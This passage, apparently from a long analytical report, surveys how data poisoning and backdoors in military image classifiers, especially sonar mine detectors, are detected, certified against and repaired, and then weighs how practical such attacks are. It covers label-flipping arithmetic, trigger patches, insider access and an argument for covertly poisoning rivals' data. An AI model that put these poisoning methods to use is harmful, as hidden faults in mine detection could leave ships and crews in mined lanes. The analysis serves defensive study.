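Even careful screening can leave corrupted examples in an archive. During training, developers can limit the harm those examples do. They can then inspect the finished model, and crews can check its results on missions. Published tests of these defences mostly use optical images, and some use radar. The sonar evidence concerns ordinary performance checks, not attacks.

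### Giving suspect labels less weight

A loss function, such as cross-entropy, measures the mismatch between a network's predictions and the labels, and training reduces it. With cross-entropy, each image's effect on the network is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the score the network gives to the image's label, so images whose labels score lowest have the most effect. This speeds up learning when those labels are correct, but it also makes the network learn incorrect labels.

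A robust loss weakens the push from labels with very low scores. One family of robust losses is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q lies between 0 and 1. The push is then p^q × (1 − p). As q approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is simply 1 − p.

| Score for the label (p) | Push with cross-entropy | Push with q = 0.7 | Push with q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
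| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If an attacker relabels an obvious mine as background and the network scores it 0.95 for "target", the false label has a score of only 0.05. At q = 1, that label therefore has about a twentieth of the influence it would have with cross-entropy. In a radar experiment on a steel buoy, Zang and colleagues used a noise-tolerant training method that preserved much of the detection rate, which suggests that such training can work on a real sensor.

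A robust loss can treat a rare mine like a labelling error. Only one in 20 images in the NATO sonar training set shows a target, so early in training a network may score almost everything as background. A half-buried mine correctly labelled "target" then also has a score of 0.05, and the robust loss gives it as little weight as the false label. Gerg and Cowen instead gave extra weight to hard examples, which helps a network learn rare mines but also gives wrong labels more influence.

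A robust loss also changes what the scores mean. At q = 1, the score approaches 1 if more than half of similar images are labelled "target" and 0 if fewer than half are, rather than approaching the share itself. This helps if an attacker has relabelled 26% of the unmistakable mines at random, because their score rises from 0.74 back to 1. But a contact with a 30% chance of being a mine now scores 0, and a navy that investigates everything above 0.2 would ignore it. If the attacker has relabelled 60 of 100 cylinders, the robust loss makes the attack more damaging, because the cylinders' score falls from 0.4 to 0.

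One compromise is to use the robust loss only for images labelled "background". People can check the roughly 690 training targets by hand, but they could hardly check the other 13,000 images. The network would learn a score of a / (1 − a), capped at 1, where a is the share of similar images labelled "target". The cylinders would score 0.67, so the classifier would again report them. However, a rock with a true probability of 0.45 of being a target would score 0.82, so the navy would have to investigate more false alarms.

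### Voting with a guarantee

Partition voting provides a provable defence without requiring a judgement about each label. The developer splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each part and reports the class with the most votes. Each image's assignment to a part must depend only on the image itself, for instance on the remainder when its hash is divided by 25, so that adding one image does not move the others. The developer must also fix every random choice in the training procedure beforehand.

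Suppose 20 of 25 models label a contact "target" and five label it "background". Inserting or removing one training example affects one part, so it can change one vote at most. Seven changed votes leave "target" ahead by 13 to 12, and an eighth would reverse the result. In general, if the leading class has n₁ votes and the next has n₂, the prediction withstands r inserted or removed examples as long as

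r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Changing a label also affects only one model, but changing an image can affect two, because its new hash may move it to another part.

This defence leaves each model very little data to learn from. If the developer divides the NATO training set into 25 parts, each model gets about 555 images, of which only about 28 show targets. The guarantee is also small compared with the attacks considered so far. Even a unanimous vote of 25 models withstands only 12 corrupted examples. To withstand 60 false labels, the developer would need at least 121 models and a unanimous vote, and each model would have fewer than six targets to learn from.

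An attack that exceeds the guarantee may still fail, but voting gives no particular reason to expect it to. If an attacker relabels 60 of 100 cylinders, each of the 25 parts receives about four cylinders, on average more than two of them mislabelled, so most of the models may learn the same error. Voting is better suited to attacks that use only a few poisoned images, such as images of a few staged objects. If a survey produces several images of each decoy, the developer can put all the images of an object in the same part, so that each decoy affects only one vote.

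A navy can set the threshold below a simple majority. If it investigates any contact with at least five of the 25 votes for "target", a mine with 20 votes will still be investigated after losing up to 15 of them, compared with seven under a simple majority. But an empty patch of seabed with two votes then needs only three more to become a false alarm.

Researchers measure such methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the models classify correctly by a large enough margin to withstand a given number of corrupted examples. Like ordinary accuracy, it can mislead when targets are rare, so mine hunters need it calculated for targets alone. On the NATO test set, 25 models that labelled every image "background" would have a certified accuracy of 97% against 12 corrupted examples.

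The proof covers only the data that the developer splits. If all 25 models start from the same pretrained network, a backdoor in that network could affect every vote. An altered simulator could also corrupt images in every part.

Certified defences remain immature. In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues listed them among the persistent gaps in computer vision research. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that most repair methods are improvised for one task and that attackers can adapt to them. They called for more methods with reliable guarantees and cited randomised smoothing, which adds noise during training, as one approach. For a navy with a few hundred mine images, partition voting is therefore more useful as a supplementary check than as the main classifier.

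### Looking for a backdoor in the activations

Activation clustering screens training images by their activations, using the K-means algorithm to split the images with each label into two groups. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* points out that K-means produces two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. The developer therefore has to measure how distinct they are, often with the silhouette score:

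(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an image's average distance from the other images in its own group, and b is its average distance from the images in the other group. The score is 0.75 if a is 1 and b is 4, but falls to 0.25 if a is 3 and b is still 4. A high average score suggests that the label covers two different kinds of image, one of which may be poisoned.

K-means separated poisoned images perfectly on two standard datasets of small images when the trigger was easy to see, but performed poorly when the trigger was a single pixel. Its replacement, a statistical model that determines the number of groups automatically, did better. In sonar, natural differences between seabeds could also produce a high score. A buyer who has the classifier but not its training data cannot use the method.

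### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger reconstruction starts from the finished model, usually with a few clean images. Neural Cleanse, the best-known version, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign other images to that class. It minimises

classification error + λ × size of the changed area

where λ controls how strongly the search favours small changes. If the attacker has planted a shortcut to one class, the change needed for that class should be unusually small. To judge this, the software calculates

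|size − median size| / (1.48 × median deviation from the median)

and treats a score above 2 as suspicious. Suppose the changes for seven classes cover 92, 96, 98, 100, 104, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 98 and the median deviation is 6, so the class that needs only 20 pixels scores about 8.8.

This test can't work on a classifier with only two classes. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both deviate from it equally and always score 0.67. A navy with a classifier for "mine" and "background" would need to compare the sizes with something else, such as the sizes found in models it trusts.

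A small change to an image can alter a classifier's output even when no one has poisoned the classifier. For example, adding a bright highlight and a dark shadow to empty sand should make a sonar classifier report a mine. Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a tool that addresses this problem. It identifies the parts of the network that distinguish two classes in clean images, then checks whether the reconstructed trigger mostly affects the same parts. If it does, the trigger is probably a natural feature of the class. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2 to 41%.

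Neither trigger reconstruction nor clustering is a good test for label flipping. A network that has learned to classify cylinders as background has no trigger to find, and the cylinders may form just another natural group within the background class.

### Results on satellite images

Brewer tested activation clustering and Neural Cleanse on the two optical datasets of roads and land use, and found existing defences "generally ineffective" against this kind of attack on satellite data. Brewer then proposed a version of activation clustering that accounts for the similarity between classes, to diagnose which models are vulnerable.

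Two years later, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*. They used EuroSAT, a set of about 27,000 small Sentinel-2 satellite images in ten land-cover classes. They added a white square to 10% of the training images and relabelled them "river". The attack succeeded 100% of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed within about two percentage points of the clean model's 93%. They then tried eight defences against squares from 2 to 10 pixels wide.

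| Defence | What it does | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs the smallest trigger for each class | 8 of 35, over four types of network |
| TABOR | Does the same, with extra rules against implausible triggers | 2 of 9, each time naming several target classes |
| DeepInspect | Uses a second network to generate possible triggers | 2 of 9 |
| GangSweep | Also generates triggers, and checks whether they stay consistent between images | 2 of 9 |
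| Pixel Backdoor | Searches directly for a few altered pixels | 1 of 9 |
| Activation clustering | Groups images by their activations | 1 of 9 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes little-used parts of the network, then retrains it | 0 of 9 |
| STRIP | Overlays other images on each input and watches whether the answer changes | 6 of 9 |

These are poor results against a plain, visible trigger. They show no clear relationship to the size of the square. Neural Cleanse succeeded five times on one type of network but never on another, so a buyer who got a negative result could not tell whether the model was clean or was a type on which the method fails.

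Repair sometimes worked even where detection had failed. Islam and colleagues took the triggers that Neural Cleanse had reconstructed for "river", added them to clean images, labelled the images correctly and trained the model further on them. The attack success rate fell below 20% for five of the nine sizes, but stayed at 100% for one. The researchers already knew that "river" was the attacker's target, whereas a buyer would not know this.

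Vaidyanathan and Danet (2022) had a much better result with optical imagery. In *Detecting trojans in satellite imagery AI applications*, they used a generative network to detect backdoors in land-use classifiers with 89% accuracy. That could help in deciding which models to examine further, but not which to reject outright. If one delivered model in 100 had a backdoor and the detector was right 89% of the time on both clean and poisoned models, 92% of the models it flagged would be clean.

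### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, ran a series of competitions from 2020. In each round, research teams submitted software to identify the poisoned models in a hidden set. The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's weights without running the model on any images. It is fast, but it works best when the models are small and there are others to compare them with. Trigger reconstruction needs more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach.

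The round closest to military surveillance tested object detectors. According to *object detection feb2023* by NIST, the US standards institute that helped run the tests, one of the round's aims was to find out how detection software copes with different kinds of images, including aerial images from the DOTA collection. The triggers made the object detectors misclassify, miss, misplace or invent objects. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the training material as 128 models, half of them poisoned.

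A team led by Purdue University achieved an AUROC of 0.93 in that round. It scored 0.96 in an earlier round on object detectors and 0.90 to 0.92 in the four early rounds on image classifiers, where other teams' reconstruction methods scored between 0.61 and 0.93. The earlier scanners would have taken an average of 50 hours to check one object detector, while Purdue's took a few hundred seconds.

Preparation probably explains much of the contrast with the EuroSAT results. TrojAI teams could tune their software on dozens of models known to be clean or poisoned, whereas Islam and colleagues applied existing methods to a new kind of image. Reese and colleagues warn that detectors easily overfit to the models they are tuned on, and that small changes in how a developer trains a model can make detectors unreliable. To match TrojAI's scores, a navy would probably have to train its own reference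 set of clean and deliberately poisoned sonar models.

Backdoors may be harder to detect when their triggers work less reliably. In a round on language models, the four leading detectors had perfect scores on the official test, but when evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did about as well as chance. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference to detection. Both results come from text models, but weak triggers could also matter for mine classifiers, because an enemy laying many mines might accept a trigger that hides only some of them.

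Some clean models also respond to triggers that nobody planted. A model may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut without touching the training data. These natural weaknesses caused false alarms in TrojAI's tests. Such false alarms are still useful to a navy because they reveal faults that need correcting.

### Repairing a model

Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. TrojAI measured partial repairs with a score called fidelity:

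(share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair)

If a repair reduces attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.85. For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy was lost in the repair.

In a round on image classifiers, simple weight pruning had a fidelity of 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%, so applying it to every delivered model as a precaution would ruin the clean ones. A newer method compares each image's activations with those of 300 reference images and corrects any that look suspicious. It had a fidelity of 0.97 and reduced attack success to 7%.

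The better method depends on suitable reference images. In a related test, replacing them with images from another domain raised attack success from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 97% to 90%. The developers trained the method on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned, and no comparable set of sonar classifiers is public. Fidelity would also barely change if a repair left the classifier unable to recognise one rare type of mine.

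### Training shared between organisations

Partners in federated learning cannot inspect one another's images, but the coordinator can compare the model updates they send. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this kind for synthetic aperture radar and tests it on the MSTAR vehicle images and a collection of ship images.

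In each round of training, the central server does three things:

1. It applies a wavelet transform to each participant's changes, which separates broad patterns from fine ones, and measures the energy at each position. It flags positions where the gap between the highest and lowest participant is unusually large.
2. It generates training images with realistic radar speckle and an added pattern, guided by the flagged positions, and sends them to the participants. Training on these images is meant to make the shared model less sensitive to triggers.
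3. It scores how abruptly each participant's changes and predictions have shifted since the previous round. Participants with larger shifts get less weight, and those above a cutoff get none.

The experiment had ten participants and 200 rounds. Malicious participants added a small bright trigger to some of their images and changed the labels. The table shows results on MSTAR as the share of poisoned images increased.

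| Method of combining changes | Attack success, 10% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Attack success, 30% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 88.5% | 95.7% | 97.3% | 85.3% |
| Median | 36.8% | 49.1% | 57.8% | 85.6% |
| Lockdown, the best earlier defence | 10.7% | 16.2% | 22.9% | 86.9% |
| The new defence | 3.2% | 5.7% | 8.9% | 88.9% |

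When three of the ten participants were malicious, the new defence reduced the attack success rate from 98.6% to 10.2%, and accuracy on clean images also improved.

Hou and colleagues use the same symbol for the attacker's trigger and for the pattern that the server adds to its training images, which makes it harder to predict how well the defence would work against an unknown attacker. If the two were the same in the experiment, the server had information that a real defender would lack.

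The comparison between participants assumes an honest server and can mistake legitimate differences for poisoning. If one navy is the only partner with recordings of rippled seabed, its changes may stand out for that reason, and giving them less weight would make the shared model worse on ripples. A partner whose old archive contains the same false labels in every round may show no abrupt shift, so the comparison could miss them.

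### Independent checks on missions

On a mission, the most useful check on a classifier comes from a source that was not trained on the same data, such as an underwater camera. However, crews often send a second sensor only to the contacts that the first has flagged. This removes false alarms but can't reveal a mine that the first sensor missed.

To find missed mines, the camera has to inspect some of the seabed that the classifier labelled empty. Suppose ten missed mines lie scattered over that ground and the camera recognises any mine it passes. Inspecting a random 5% of the ground gives a 40% chance of finding at least one. The camera would have to cover about 26% to raise that chance to 95%.

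A separately trained model can examine every sonar image using far fewer resources. If two models each find 90% of mines and flag 5% of the background, and their errors are independent, together they find 99% of mines and flag nearly 10% of the background. On the NATO test set, false alarms would rise from about 1,030 to about 2,000. The benefit would be smaller if the models shared data, a simulator or a pretrained network. Crews can limit the extra work by first reviewing the contacts that only the second model reports, and by looking for one type of mine that recurs among them.

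Human reviewers can find ordinary errors efficiently by checking unflagged images with borderline scores. But a poisoned model may give a mine a high score for "background", so reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged images. They may still miss a buried mine or accept a convincing decoy.

Software can also test each input for a trigger while the vehicle is working. STRIP, which did best in the EuroSAT test, overlays other images on the input and treats it as suspicious if the classifier's answer stays the same. This could cause false alarms on the seabed, because sand overlaid with more sand is still background. Reese and colleagues suggest setting aside suspicious inputs with a filter that needs little computation, then using them later to correct the model. In mine hunting, the software should pass a rejected image to a person as a possible contact, because discarding an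 image of a mine would have the same effect as missing the mine.

### Inserting known objects as a running test

The object insertion method that Guerneve and colleagues developed for side-scan sonar could also be used to test for sudden faults. Software on the vehicle would measure the share of inserted mines of each known type that the classifier finds, and compare it with the classifier's past record.

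Suppose a classifier normally finds 90% of inserted cylinders, and the software raises a warning if it finds fewer than 40 out of 50. A classifier working normally would trigger a false warning less than 1% of the time. If detection fell to 70%, the software would raise a warning 92% of the time. Repeating the test on 200 images would still produce about two false warnings per mission, so crews should look for a run of warnings about one type of mine.

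Terrain complicates the comparison, because detection also gets worse in areas of marine growth. Running an older model on the same altered images helps to separate the two causes. Guerneve and colleagues compared their two methods in a simulated mission, where terrain was the main cause of poor detection. The simulation did not include the marine animals and acoustic artefacts that real missions would have, but the researchers planned to add them later.

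This check finds only faults that the inserted objects expose. It would miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from those objects, or a fault affecting a type of mine that nobody has modelled. It would also give false reassurance if an attacker had altered the digital models of the mines.

### Falling back and removing the bad data

A navy that suspects its classifier has been poisoned needs a substitute in the meantime. The simplest is an older model, stored with a digital signature and tested on mines whose identity divers have confirmed. Its developers should know which data it was trained on, because an older model trained on the same poisoned examples offers no protection.

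The older model may be worse overall. If it finds 80% of mines, and the new one finds 90% of every type except one that it never reports, the new model finds more mines in total as long as the missed type makes up less than about 11% of them. But an enemy who knew of the fault could lay only that type. The navy can avoid choosing between the models by running both and investigating what either reports, though this produces more false alarms. If the navy retrained because the enemy had introduced a new mine, the older model may not recognise it, and people will have to search the raw images.

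Recovery then starts from a confirmed miss, such as a mine that a diver found and the classifier did not report. Developers can run saved versions of the model on the image of that mine to find the first version that misses it. If there are 16 versions and the fault persists once it appears, they can find the first faulty one in four steps by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. They can then check the data added just before that version first. They can also compare the model's activations on the mine image with its activations on the training images, and list the most similar images labelled "background". The approach works less well if the false labels came from several sources over a long period, or if the model only ever saw a few similar mines.

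Deleting everything from a suspect source can itself do harm. If an attacker relabelled 60 of 100 cylinder images, deleting those 60 would leave the next model with only 40 to learn from. Correcting the labels would restore all 100, if someone can establish what each image shows. In either case, developers should keep a sealed copy of the original files as evidence and in case they have blamed the wrong source.

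Developers should retrain from a model that predates the suspect data, because further training of the poisoned model may leave part of a backdoor in place. In a federated system, they return to a version saved before the malicious partner joined and repeat the later rounds without that partner, since its past changes are mixed in with everyone else's. They then test the new model on the confirmed miss and on other mines of the same type that they kept out of training.

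The faulty model's output may have supplied labels for later training sets, and those labels could bring the error back. Ships may also still be using lanes that the model helped to clear, so the navy has to re-examine the recordings from those lanes and search again where the recordings are not good enough.

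## How practical poisoning is against a protected military programme

Researchers who study poisoning usually have free access to the training data. A real adversary would have to reach a protected archive and wait months or years for a result, and might never learn whether the attack had worked. Two writers on national security nevertheless present poisoning as a useful weapon, but researchers who tried it on images of military vehicles have doubts.

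### The case for poisoning

In the Lieber Institute article of June 2025, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should covertly poison the data of rivals such as China and Russia. Conti considers using a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme the most difficult and dangerous method, but also the most likely to succeed. The engineer could add small distortions over a long period, or plant a backdoor that stays inactive until a conflict.

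Poisoning could be useful even if it worked imperfectly. Conti expects it only to make misidentification more likely, and suggests combining it with camouflage and decoys. An attack would take little effort compared with finding it. Commanders who stopped trusting their targeting software might also return to slower human analysis, and Hershkovitz thinks suspicion of poisoning alone could have this effect.

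Hershkovitz calls poisoning "a practical method" because an adversary does not need to break into a classified network. Defence agencies often fine-tune public models, so corrupting a widely used model or dataset may be enough. He also argues that dormant poisoning weakens deterrence, because a government cannot threaten to punish an attack it has not detected. He adds that a poisoned satellite classifier could go unnoticed for months, because analysts have no easy way to check its results on the ground.

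These two works are not independent evidence, because Hershkovitz cites Conti for several of his military claims. He also illustrates latent poisoning with an experiment in which stickers made software misread a stop sign. That was an evasion attack, because the researchers altered the sign and not the training data.

### TNO's doubts

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO assumed an attacker who could secretly change any share of the images and labels, but their attack still worked poorly unless they corrupted a large part of the data. They found no reliable rule for choosing the patch size and poisoning rate, so an attacker would need trial and error, which the researchers presume an outsider could not do. They add that people inspecting the data, or testing the model on correct labels, could notice that a fifth or more of the labels were wrong.

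They also expect thorough testing to expose any model that fails completely on one class without needing a trigger. That is reasonable for a common class such as trucks, but testers can overlook a model's failure to recognise a rare type of mine.

TNO tested one kind of attack on a small set of optical images, mostly taken from the ground. Its results are good evidence that this attack is impractical, but much weaker evidence that poisoning in general is. Attacks that change only a few labels seem to take less effort but, like Dahme's attack, they assume that the attacker can write to the archive.

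### Getting to the data

The disagreement arises partly because people have different systems in mind. Poisoning public data suits an attack on a classifier of satellite or aerial photographs. An attacker targeting a classifier that a navy trains on its own sonar recordings would more likely have to go through an insider, a supplier or an ally.

Conti argues that human access of this kind is not hypothetical, citing the fact that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay after graduating. But people who stay in the United States are not working in Chinese military laboratories. The figure suggests that American agencies could find recruits with useful contacts, but changing labels in a Chinese archive would require much more than that.

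An intruder who reached the archive would have options besides poisoning. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that, for attackers with cyber access, ordinary attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. Poisoning has two advantages over sabotage. It can keep working after the intruder has lost access, and operators may mistake its effects for ordinary errors, whereas they would soon notice a wiped server.

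### Rehearsal and feedback

Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organisation RAND, measured how much an evasion attacker gains from inside knowledge. The test network classified 73% of small colour photographs correctly. An attacker with a complete copy of the network reduced this to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to practise on a substitute, still reduced it to 18%. The substitute may have been unusually close to the real network because the photographs were so uniform. A poisoner needs even less knowledge of the network, because the developer's own training builds the fault into it.

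A poisoner could likewise rehearse on a substitute, which partly answers TNO's point about trial and error. But TNO's results suggest that the best settings may not transfer between models. At 30% poisoning, an attacker who rehearsed on YOLOv3 would have chosen a 15-pixel patch. On YOLOv10, that patch succeeded 19% of the time, less than half as often as the best one.

Rehearsal also cannot show what happened inside the real programme. As an invented example, suppose an attack has a 70% chance of completing each of five independent steps: entering the archive, escaping the screening, teaching the model the fault, surviving retraining and meeting the right conditions in war. The whole attack would then work only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

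An insider who sees the test results could improve the odds of success and would know when to try again. An outsider might learn whether the poisoning worked only in wartime, by watching whether the navy finds the mines. Until then, it would be rash to build a war plan around an attack that the outsider cannot check. This is the attacker's counterpart to Hershkovitz's point about deterrence.

### Surviving the next retraining

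A small amount of new, correctly labelled data can cancel label flipping. In the earlier example, an attacker relabels 60 of 100 cylinders as background, and an ideal classifier then scores a cylinder 0.4. If the navy adds 21 correctly labelled cylinder images, 61 of the 121 are labelled "target". The score rises just above 0.5, and the classifier reports cylinders again. Several sonar passes over a few mines that divers had identified could supply that many images. The attacker would have to keep corrupting new labels to maintain the fault.

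A backdoor is harder to dilute, because images of unmarked mines do not contradict it. Only correctly labelled images of mines carrying the trigger would, and the navy may have none until the enemy uses the trigger. If the poisoned images stay in the archive, a backdoor could survive many rounds of retraining and then stop working soon after its first use. One use might be enough for an enemy who wants to close a strait in the first week of a war.

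### The cost of being caught

Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare attacks on AI with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when the side that recognised a countermeasure sooner gained the advantage. Defenders can usually retrain a model against an attack once they identify it, but how long they take to notice it is far less predictable, especially when the attack makes a system miss objects.

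One of RAND's reassuring calculations does not apply to poisoning. It shows that if a patch hid a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but a poisoned model could make the same error in every frame.

A defender who discovered the poisoning could also repair the archive, search for the insider and recheck everything that person had touched. Conti expects rivals to try to poison the United States' data too, and considers the country particularly exposed because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data.

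### Simpler ways to hide an object

RAND's report offers the most direct comparison with other kinds of deception, although it tested evasion, not poisoning. In its scenario, an adversary tries to hide a valuable vehicle from cameras, synthetic aperture radar and radio interception. The table also includes a test from *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO. None of the tests used sonar.

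| Sensor | Method of deception | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Camera on a drone | Printed patches on and around a Jeep | The patches stopped distracting the detectors above about 100 feet, though digital versions had cut detection almost to zero |
| Synthetic aperture radar | Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles | The detection score fell from 57% to 32%, then returned to 56% after retraining |
| Voice recordings | Noise calculated to fool an AI model | Speaker identification fell from 82% to 70% |
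| Voice recordings | Ordinary static | Speaker identification fell from 82% to 56% |
| Voice recordings | Lower sampling rate | Speaker identification fell from 82% to 32% |
| Visible and infrared cameras | A faint pattern added to the video, using full knowledge of the model | The median detection score fell by more than 95% in the main infrared tests |

In the voice test, two crude methods that required no knowledge of the model did more damage than the sophisticated one. The sophisticated noise was designed to fool transcription software, though, and the researchers tested it on speaker identification. The video attack was far more effective, but van Lier and colleagues call it a worst case because the attacker needs the complete model to design the pattern and access to the video to apply it. They think military security makes this unlikely.

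Jamming can fool people as well as software. Zhang and colleagues note that a transmitter could add noise or false objects to a radar image, so an adversary would have little reason to settle for a disturbance that affects only AI. They did not test this, and the transmitter would need to track the radar very accurately. They also left out decoys, which can waste analysts' time but give the defender examples for retraining.

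An enemy can sometimes hide mines just by choosing where to lay them. In the earlier search example, the navy would miss an average of 0.5 of ten mines on flat ground and 1.6 of ten on complex ground, so choosing complex ground more than triples the number missed without any tampering. A corrupted map would raise the average to 4, but only if the enemy knew where the map was wrong.

Poisoning makes more sense for an adversary who already has an insider and wants to hide many objects from a whole fleet than for one who wants to hide a single vehicle next week, when hiding it under a camouflage net or in a barn would work better.

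### Legal authority and civilian harm

Conti argues that poisoning a rival's military data fits the definition of covert action in Title 50 of the US Code, which is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the government's role. Title 50 requires a finding by the president and notice to Congress for such action. An intelligence agency would lead the operation with technical help from the Pentagon, much as several agencies worked together on the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound.

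The definition is broad enough to support that reading. Conti's other legal source is weaker. A Pentagon manual on intelligence activities, DoDM 5240.01, permits the department's intelligence units to access or exploit foreign military technology, and Conti infers that they may also degrade it. He acknowledges that the manual does not name specific cyber techniques, and a critic could object that studying a system is different from sabotaging it. Even if US law authorises the operation, it could still violate the other state's sovereignty under international law, which the article does not discuss.

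Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime, but would apply its principles as policy. Planners would target only military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. This could be difficult, because the detectors in TNO's experiment often reported a "military truck" even without the patch, and some of these errors were probably civilian cars misclassified as military trucks. Label flipping cannot be limited in this way because it has no trigger.

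If poisoned data led a system to strike a civilian car, the state that fired would still have its own legal duties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The poisoner's legal position is less clear because the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence, and lawyers could disagree over whether corrupting data months earlier counts as one, even if the poisoner could foresee the strike.

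A poisoned mine classifier could endanger merchant crews by leading a navy to believe that a mined shipping lane is clear. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines requires states that use anchored contact mines to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. Secretly preventing the other side from finding those mines would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

Conti warns that a rival that found signs of tampering could blame the United States for civilian deaths. A state that had struck civilians through its own carelessness could also falsely claim that someone had poisoned its data, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim.

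### Red-team exercises

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a programme to test such attacks outside the laboratory. The programme's public description, *SABER*, says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown, which is consistent with both sides of the dispute.

DARPA's SABER programme is building a red team, a group that plays the attacker to expose weaknesses. The programme is due to last 24 months, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the team would plan for four months, spend nine months on four exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, then repeat the process with drones. Bastian thinks earlier work focused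 too much on the model, and wants to test everything around it, including the sensors and the data pipeline.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets rules on several of the disputed points. The red team will attack with four levels of access, starting from full knowledge of the system, and will experiment with different levels of stealth. It will test poisoned data pipelines, but DARPA does not guarantee that the defenders will retrain on the poisoned data. In laboratory experiments, researchers assume that this retraining happens. The team's score will also depend on whether it worsens the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle.

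DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The official notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates the award to February 1, so SABER will end in early 2028 if the 24 months run from then. Both documents describe plans and contain no results. The programme is secret, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish. It tests only ground vehicles and drones, so even full publication would not show how practical poisoning is against sonar classifiers.

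### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A convincing test would use a protected archive and give the attackers only the access that an intelligence service could plausibly obtain. The defenders would screen, train and retrain as usual, without knowing whether an attack was under way. Testers would record how often the corrupted examples reached the training set, how many more targets the poisoned model missed than a clean model did, how many retrainings the fault survived and whether anyone noticed. For comparison, a second team would spend the same budget on decoys, camouflage and jamming.

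The test would need many attempts. If each of SABER's four ground-vehicle exercises included one independent poisoning attempt and all four failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Twenty failures in twenty attempts would lower that limit to 14%. A success by attackers with full access would prove that the attack can work, but it would be weak evidence of an outsider's chances.

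Exercises cannot show how often foreign intelligence services have people who can change military training data. That evidence would have to come from counterintelligence investigations, such as one that led to the prosecution of someone caught altering labels.
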